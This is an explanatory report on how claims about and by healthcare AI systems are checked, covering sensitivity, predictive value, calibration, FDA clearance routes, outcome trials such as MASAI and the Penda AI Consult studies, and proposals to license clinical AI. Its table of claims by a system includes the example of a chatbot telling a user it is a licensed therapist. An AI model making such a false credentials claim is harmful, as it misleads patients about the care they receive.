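# Verifying claims made about and by AI systems in safety-critical healthcare

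## Kinds of claim and the measures used to check them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in healthcare read scans, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, draft clinical notes and answer medical questions. Much of this work is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Makers, sellers, researchers and regulators publish claims about a system, which describe what it does and how well it does it. The system's own output also contains claims, such as how likely a diagnosis is or which study supports it, and these are claims by a system. Checking either kind requires evidence that would look different if the claim were false, and the evidence that meets this test varies considerably between claims.

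### Claims about a system

The most basic claim is the intended use: the task, patients, users and setting for which a maker offers a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, looks beyond the label to determine this use. Under the legal definition in the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), advertising and even spoken statements can show what a firm intends. The paper gives the example of software that tells patients which interactions between a herb and a drug the literature reports. Its intended-use claim is true if the software does only that. A version built on generative AI, which produces new text or images, might also give treatment advice by recommending a different herb and drug.

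Accuracy claims are the most familiar kind. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) cites models that check MRI scans for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. The models detected 87–97% of the tears and correctly identified 86–100% of the knees without one. Such figures hold for a product only if someone independently established which ligaments were torn, the test scans were not used to develop the model, and the tested patients resemble the buyer's. For example, metal implants from earlier surgery distort the image, so a figure from unoperated knees may not hold for patients who have had a repair.

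A claimed rate of serious errors takes more to check. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies advertised a very low rate of severe hallucinations (statements that the patient's record does not support) for software that summarises charts. Such a rate depends on a definition of "severe", reviewers who can spot inventions and omissions, and enough reviewed summaries for rare errors to appear.

Claims of benefit to patients need a comparison. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a hospital that credits a sepsis alert with saving lives has to know how similar patients fared without it. An accurate alert could save nobody if staff had already started antibiotics. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of patient-centred outcomes, which covers deaths, strokes, readmissions,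 quality of life and the ability to function. It classes diagnostic accuracy as a surrogate and faster workflow as a process measure.

Makers often add that a clinician stays in control. This is a safeguard only if the clinician overrules wrong outputs while still accepting right ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) collects evidence that people often fail to do this. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 members of the public, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy on reasoning puzzles by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Teng and colleagues gave diagnostic questions to 111 pre-clinical medical students. Misleading AI advice cut the students' accuracy from 21.9% to 9.2%, and 70.3% of their errors matched the answer the AI had endorsed. The 21.9% baseline suggests that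 the questions were well beyond these students, so the effect would probably differ in size for a consultant. The results still justify testing the claim of clinician control separately.

### Claims by a system

These arrive one patient at a time, inside the output.

| Kind of claim | Clinical example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | An X-ray tool puts the probability of pneumonia at 87% | Of all patients who get that figure, about 87 in 100 have pneumonia |
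| Explanation | A tool that advises on taking a patient off a ventilator lists oxygen level as its main reason | The oxygen level really drove the advice |
| Citation | An answer about a drug dose names a trial | The trial exists, supports the dose and covers patients like this one |
| Report of an action | An assistant writes that it has sent a referral | The receiving clinic has the referral |
| Credentials | A chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed therapist | A licensing board has issued it a licence |

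A nurse can check a claim about a referral with a phone call. An 87% probability of pneumonia is harder to check, because the figure is compatible with a single patient either having pneumonia or not. Only the outcomes of many such cases can show it to be wrong. Explanations are hard to check for another reason. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of methods that fit a simple model around one patient's case to imitate the complex model there. The resulting explanation may describe the simple model correctly but the complex model wrongly.

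Researchers can collect many claims of one kind made by a system and count how often they are correct. The result is a claim about the system ("its citations are right 95% of the time"), which can be checked with the usual measures for such claims.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Most published accuracy claims concern a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. The Epic Sepsis Model, software that Abulibdeh and colleagues describe as running in more than half of US hospitals, did badly by these measures. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

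A doctor looking at an alarm wants a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 20% are ill | Clinic where 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 10 |
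| Ill and flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

The test is the same in both columns. In the second clinic, healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so even a 10% false-alarm rate among them swamps the true alarms. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

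where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the test classifies correctly, hides the problem completely. It is 90% in both clinics, and in the second a program that never flagged anyone would reach 99%.

Toma and Yusupov argue that a doctor cannot use sensitivity and specificity to determine whether a particular flagged patient is ill. That is true if the doctor needs certainty, but a clinic that knows how common the condition is among its patients can use these measures to calculate the probability that a flagged patient is ill. A probability of 69% calls for quite different next steps than one of 8%.

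### AUROC and calibration

Many models output a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (Polit, Bahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model by Naik and colleagues predicted from ordinary tissue slides whether breast tumours carried the oestrogen receptor, with an AUROC of 0.92 on data from 3,474 patients. Given a random tumour with the receptor and a random one without, the model would score the first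 higher about 92 times in 100.

AUROC measures how well a test ranks random pairs of patients, which is not how clinicians decide on treatment. As *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* points out, AUROC does not convey positive predictive value or performance at the cut-off a hospital will use. A test could have the same excellent AUROC in both clinics above.

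The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted event happens. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends several checks, including the ratio of observed to expected events. If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% risk of a heart attack and 200 of them have one, the model predicted 400, so the ratio is 0.5. Halving every probability would bring the ratio to 1 without changing the order of the patients, so the AUROC would stay the same. The ratio is only a first check, because a model that overstates risk in the young and understates it in the old can still have a ratio of 1.

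*Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, adds the requirement that a model should bring a net benefit over what clinicians would otherwise do. The usual method for measuring this is decision curve analysis, which weighs false alarms against caught cases. Suppose a clinic would accept nine false alarms to catch one case, and uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. If 1% of them are ill, the test catches 9 cases, but its 99 false alarms offset 11, so the clinic would do better without it. If 20% are ill, the test catches 180 cases and its 80 false alarms offset about 9, for a net gain of about 171. Treating every patient as ill would give a net gain of only about 111. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not reveal that the same test is worth using in one clinic and worse than no test in another.

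### Verification, validation and the thing under test

Engineers distinguish two ways of checking whether a system "works", called verification and validation. Jia and colleagues take their definitions from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Verification is objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

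A machine learning model learns what a torn ligament looks like from examples, so there may be no complete specification to verify it against. Developers often aim to beat human performance instead, but Jia and colleagues note that this varies between doctors and in the same doctor over time. Winkler and colleagues give an imaginary case of a badly chosen requirement. If developers reward a knee model for detecting the bright signal of an injured ligament, it may label a tear of the posterior cruciate ligament as a tear of the anterior one, which would mislead the surgeon even though the model met the requirement.

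A maker who calls a model "validated" may mean any of several things, because machine-learning researchers also use "validation" for a test on fresh data. The test is internal if it uses held-back cases from the same source as the training data, and external if it uses patients from places or times not used to build the model. Most of the models in a systematic review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), cited by Winkler and colleagues, did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

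It also matters whether a test covered the model, the product or the care patients received. Testing a model means running it on stored cases and scoring the answers. A product also includes the cut-off, the screen, the instructions built into the software, and the way it handles unusual inputs. A knee product might sensibly hand scans with metal artefacts to a radiologist, but if it does so too often, the radiologist may stop paying attention. Scoring the model alone would not reveal this problem. Testing care means comparing what happens to patients when clinicians have the product and when they do not.

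Results at one level do not always carry over to the next. In a 2024 randomised trial that Toma and Yusupov describe, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to an AI language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. AI has improved a great deal since, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the model's performance alone and that of physicians using it is still relevant. Because the cases were written, the trial did not test performance in actual patient care.

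### How a device reaches the US market

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k), a route named after a section of the device law. The maker compares its device with a "predicate", one already legally on the market, and the FDA clears the new device if the two are substantially equivalent. Under the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technological characteristics must also be the same or, if they differ, must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must then show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The guidance calls this standard "comparative", in contrast to premarket approval, the usual route for the riskiest devices, which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. The FDA generally relies on its earlier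 judgement of the predicate, and it expects more evidence as differences that could affect safety or effectiveness grow. But clearance does not establish that patients do better with the device. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012) states that a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device".

The predicate can also be fairly different from the new device. A different disease or patient group does not automatically count as a new intended use under the guidance. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found three intensive-care products whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 141 predicates for the AI devices cleared through 510(k) in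 2024, 50 of which were not AI-based. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's public records for 691 devices, 668 of which were cleared through 510(k), and found a randomised trial reported for six of the 691.

### Language models, foundation models and open-ended output

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and writes its answers word by word, each time computing how probable every possible next word is. A foundation model is a general model on which other firms build specific products. Many LLMs are foundation models, but some foundation models work on images. Polit and colleagues describe ones trained on millions of pathology slides, which developers then adapt to a single diagnostic task. If the adapted product answers yes or no, sensitivity and specificity still apply as described above, but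 they are harder to apply when the output is open-ended.

A yes-or-no answer about a patient can be marked right or wrong once someone has established the truth. A discharge summary is harder to score. It may contain thirty statements, including one that gives the wrong dose and another that is true but irrelevant, and it may omit an allergy. An adjudicator (the person or model that decides whether an output is right or harmful) has to choose what counts as an error, how bad each error is, and what a good summary would have included. Automatic comparison with a reference text, one of the measures the FDA lists for discussion, takes little effort, but a summary that leaves out a "not" can still match its reference almost word for word.

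Adjudicators also disagree. Toma and Yusupov report an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each interpreted one head scan and then graded all five answers. One model identified a fresh stroke with swelling and another an old stroke with brain shrinkage, which call for opposite treatment. The experiment used only one scan, and newer models have since replaced several of the five. Even so, if a score depends on who grades the answers, it should be accompanied by evidence of how reliable the grader is.

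Inputs are also open-ended. The FDA notes that slightly rewording a request can change a generative model's answer and that testing every possible input is not feasible. Firms that build a device on someone else's foundation model may also be unable to find out what data the model was trained on. Restricting what users can enter and what the product can return makes the older measures usable again, but it removes much of the flexibility that made the technology attractive.

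The same paper concludes that a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a non-generative predicate, which would rule out 510(k) clearance based on that predicate. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in the second half of 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". The FDA does not regulate some software that drafts notes or insurance requests, so hospitals can receive claims about it that no device regulator has reviewed.

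People who work on these systems disagree about what evidence should settle a claim. Abulibdeh and colleagues want prospective trials that show whether patients are better off. Others would examine an AI system much as medical trainees are examined, and the FDA invited comment on this idea in an August 2026 discussion paper. Safety engineers such as Jia and colleagues ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Advocates of local validation say that results from elsewhere are not enough and that each hospital must test the system on its own patients. Those who put disclosure first want the maker to publish the system's purpose, data, test results and limits so that outsiders can judge the claims.

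## The case for trials that measure patient outcomes

An accurate output helps a patient only if someone notices it and changes a decision because of it, and the new decision turns out better than the old one would have. Accuracy studies cover none of these steps. Advocates of outcome trials therefore want any claim of better care to rest on a comparison, planned in advance, of how patients fare with and without the system.

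Trials should assign participants to groups at random where possible. Hospitals that buy AI early may differ from the rest in money, staff and patients, and random assignment evens out such differences on average, including unmeasured ones. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that AI tools "must be life-tested before they can be called life-saving". They point to new drugs, which firms cannot sell in the United States without evidence from clinical trials.

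### How many devices have had such a trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues' survey, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, covers the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used software to extract trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries of the devices. Each number identifies an entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials. They then searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for papers containing those numbers, and separately for device names alongside words such as "mortality". Reviewers read the register entries and classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main outcome, which investigators name in advance.

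Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Of these, 12 had results posted on the register, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and 3 had a trial with a patient-centred primary endpoint. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as the main outcome, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and 32 were sponsored by companies. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of all the devices but only three of the trials.

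The figure of three is probably too low. This method finds a registered trial only if its number appears in the FDA's summary, so it can easily miss a trial that academics started after clearance. It seems to have missed MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. MASAI has a ClinicalTrials.gov number (Contemporary OB/GYN, *Trial shows higher sensitivity with AI-supported breast cancer screening*, 2026) and tested an FDA-cleared product, yet the survey lists no trial that took place in a single country outside the United States. The survey also leaves out unregistered studies and companies' unpublished ones. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which relied on the FDA's summaries alone, found 49 devices with prospectively collected data among only 691. The survey may also overcount in places, since its own table labels 4 of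 the 34 trials retrospective.

Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still have no trial on patient outcomes. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that lacking such a trial does not mean a device is unsafe or useless. The gap may also not be specific to AI, since the survey has no comparison group of other devices. In the wider literature, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) found prospective validation uncommon among 275 publications, even though its selection gave priority to prospective, randomised and deployment studies, among others.

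### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Advocates of trials have a good historical example in computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, after promising studies in which the software marked cancers on selected sets of mammograms. Uptake was slow until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for under 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

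CAD performed poorly in practice. At seven US facilities that introduced it between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. Radiologists there found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Defenders of CAD could reply that the mammograms were still on film and the radiologists were still learning the software.

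Lehman and colleagues addressed that reply by studying 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists read 495,818 with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%), though the researchers advise caution about this subgroup.

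Lehman and colleagues explain that, on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would mark one cancer per 1,000 women that the radiologist would otherwise have missed, along with 2,000 to 4,000 spots that were not cancer. A radiologist who has to dismiss thousands of false marks can easily dismiss the true one as well. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them. So software that is good at marking cancers may not make radiologists better at finding them.

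Both American studies were observational, so differences between the facilities or the women could account for some of the results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a randomised trial involving 31,057 women, but the trial compared one reader using CAD with two readers. This comparison is useful to a country that pays for two readers, but it does not show whether adding CAD would help a clinic with one reader.

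In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. Broad investment in CAD came years before the large studies.

### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening has since produced some of the best evidence in favour of medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas where randomised trials most strongly support a benefit. The main breast screening trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which recruited women from Sweden's national programme between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports final groups of 53,043 women with AI-supported reading and 52,872 with the usual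 reading by two radiologists.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is a fairly direct measure of what screening missed. The investigators aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse than the usual method by more than a margin fixed in advance. That is a sensible aim for a system whose main attraction is that it saves radiologists' time.

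The final results came out in January 2026. The interval cancer rates below are from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The detection rates are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. The specificity and the control group's sensitivity are from epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

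| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial met its aim, and it is much better evidence than CAD ever had. However, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstated the result by saying that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is no worse on this outcome, but not that it is better.

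The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it doesn't show how much women benefit. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some of these women will benefit from early treatment, but others may have had a tumour that would never have harmed them, and finding those tumours also raises sensitivity. The European position paper leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. To find out, researchers will need to follow women through later screening rounds and eventually compare deaths.

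A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested a different use of AI, selecting women for supplemental MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the investigators approached women whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either MRI or no MRI. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" with MRI was less than a fifth of the rate without it. This is good evidence for giving MRI to women whom the AI selects. But every woman in the trial had a high AI score, so the result does not show that AI selects women better than another method, such as breast density.

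### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested an LLM tool called AI Consult in two studies. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits in early 2025, when Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking a history. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared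 with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors on the panel. A bigger concern is that the panel judged written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve. A clinician who asks the right questions but records few of the answers will look careless to the panel. An alert that leads to fuller notes would remove that apparent error without changing the patient's care.

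*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed with a randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalation to a higher level of care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

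Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others. The trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

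The notes were better again, with 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Advocates of outcome trials can fairly point out that the tool improved the documentation reviewers saw in both studies, but neither study showed that patients recovered better. However, Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could not have detected a modest benefit. A halving seems a lot to expect from advice that clinicians are free to ignore.

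Clinicians often ignored the tool's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%. The earlier study had the same problem. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left red ones unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see them. The figure fell to 20% after Penda sped up the software, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which chance could explain, and 12.7% afterwards. The randomised trial added no such incentives. A hospital that buys such a tool without the coaching can probably expect the smaller effect.

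### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

MASAI assigned women to groups individually, which gives the most information per patient. Individual assignment works well if a clinician's experience in one group has little effect on the other. But advice about treatment can change how a clinician treats both groups. A clinician whom AI Consult has repeatedly reminded to record vital signs will start recording them for everyone, including patients who are supposed to get care without AI. The two groups then become more alike, and the trial underestimates the benefit.

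The study provides direct evidence of this carry-over. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits with a red signal at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The share stayed at 45–50% among the other clinicians, for whom the software ran in the background with its output hidden. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared.

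Both Kenyan studies therefore randomised clinicians, so that each one worked either with the tool or without it. The price is a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each extra one adds less information. The usual correction is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, with 0 meaning no more similar than those of any two patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their target of 9,000 patients was thus worth about 6,000 individually randomised ones.

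Colleagues in the same clinic can still pass on what they have learned. Randomising whole clinics would largely prevent this, but Penda has only 16. With about 560 patients in each and the same ρ, the design effect would be a little over 4, so 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as about 2,200 randomised individually. Randomising so few clinics could also leave the trial groups poorly matched, because Penda's clinics serve quite different populations. For that reason, Penda divided the clinicians within each clinic for the first study.

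The trial began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended in the same network. Unless the new groups matched the old ones, some clinicians in the control group had just spent weeks using AI Consult. Randomising them would not remove habits they had learned from the tool, and those habits would also make it look less useful than it is.

### Objections and replies

Trials are expensive. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in November 2026 will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That is about £14 per woman, and the total is small compared with the $400 million a year that Americans were spending on CAD. For a product with few users, a trial costs more relative to sales, and the maker may never earn back the money.

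Partly for this reason, advocates differ on when the trial should happen. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) places randomised trials at the launch stage, as evidence that a product is ready for clinical use. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial measuring outcomes in at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Running that last trial for all 1,357 devices would require more than 2.7 million patients. Starting with products whose makers claim a benefit to patients would be more realistic. Insurers could enforce this by paying for such products only once a trial supports the claim, and the history of CAD suggests that payment strongly affects what hospitals use.

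Delay can also harm patients if the system works. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main outcome almost five years later. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, published in 2023, gave screening programmes some evidence that AI support was not reducing detection. The Kenyan trial was much faster because its outcome took only 14 days to observe. It enrolled patients for less than three months and was published within a year of the last patient joining.

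By the time a trial's results come out, the maker has often replaced the model. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%). A comparison like this is a reasonable way to apply a trial's result to an updated model, provided the new version does the same job and does not send many more scans to a second reader.

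The objection is stronger for language models, which have improved greatly since GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark". A better model would probably give better advice, but reviewers approved of most of the red alerts in the trial, and clinicians still followed few of them fully. The trial's findings about clinicians' behaviour may well still hold for newer models, though a clinic that switches models would need evidence that its staff respond to the new one in the same way.

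The hardest objection to answer is that the most important outcomes are rare. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went into hospital. Later simulations indicated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. Abulibdeh and colleagues' minimum of 2,000 patients has the same problem. At the Kenyan treatment failure rate of 2%, a trial of that size would produce about 20 failures in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

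When an outcome is rare, trials usually count a more common event that is closely tied to it. Interval cancers are used this way in breast screening, although even there only about 175 occurred among more than 100,000 women. An assistant for primary care has no obvious equivalent, because it advises on everything from fevers to diabetes and may help each group of patients in a different way. Agweyu and colleagues consider the choice of a main outcome for such a tool an open question.

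## The case for examining AI as clinicians are examined

Several researchers would check generative AI much as medical boards check doctors. A new primary care doctor also has to deal with everything from fevers to diabetes, but boards don't require a trial of 100,000 patients first. They rely on exams that sample the doctor's knowledge, a period of supervised work, and further tests later in the doctor's career.

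The argument for examining AI as clinicians are examined rests on the range of inputs a generative AI system can receive. A program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays can be tested on a few thousand well-chosen scans that represent most of its work. For generative AI, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient either, and most people accept that a good sample plus supervision is enough.

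### Proposals to license AI

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, *JAMA*, April 2026) applies this idea to AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each one. Bergman described the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, like a resident, and clinicians would review a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined tasks in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would expire after a year or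 two. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme.

Bressman, Shachar and colleagues had made a similar proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. In their version, which Penn LDI sets out in a table, accredited health systems would host the AI's "residency". Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which licensed tasks the AI could do there, much as hospitals now decide which procedures a surgeon may perform. The AI would retake updated benchmarks every year. A licensing board could put it on probation or suspend it, and would keep a public database of disciplined models.

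Patel and Blumenthal made a similar argument in *JAMA Health Forum*. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they would treat clinical AI "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". They leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board should certify it. Patel is a senior director at Google, which develops the kind of models such a board would certify.

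The FDA also cites a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, who are lukewarm supporters of clinician-style qualification. *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare* (2025), a summary from their institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, lists it as a long-term option. The summary describes voluntary alternative pathways and adaptive rules, which rely on data from actual use, as more realistic.

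Some US states have moved ahead of Congress. Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs, and Penn LDI reports that the state and its partner company, Doctronic, treat prescribing as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for other states, would set up a licensing board but require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits market entry. A licence from a board that struggles to impose limits would be weaker evidence of competence than a doctor's licence. Bergman would rather have a federal body certify competence.

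### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued on 18 August 2026, develops the comparison with clinicians in the most detail. The FDA states that this discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The public had until 19 October to answer its 26 questions. The law firm Covington warns in its alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

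The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently a function acts, from giving information that does not steer the user, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by a consultancy that helps firms get devices cleared, gives several of the discussion paper's examples. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is fairly low on independence because it only directs an action, but high on consequences because a wrong answer could be fatal. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own is at the top of the independence scale, but a mistake would usually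 do much less harm. Software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own would be high on both.

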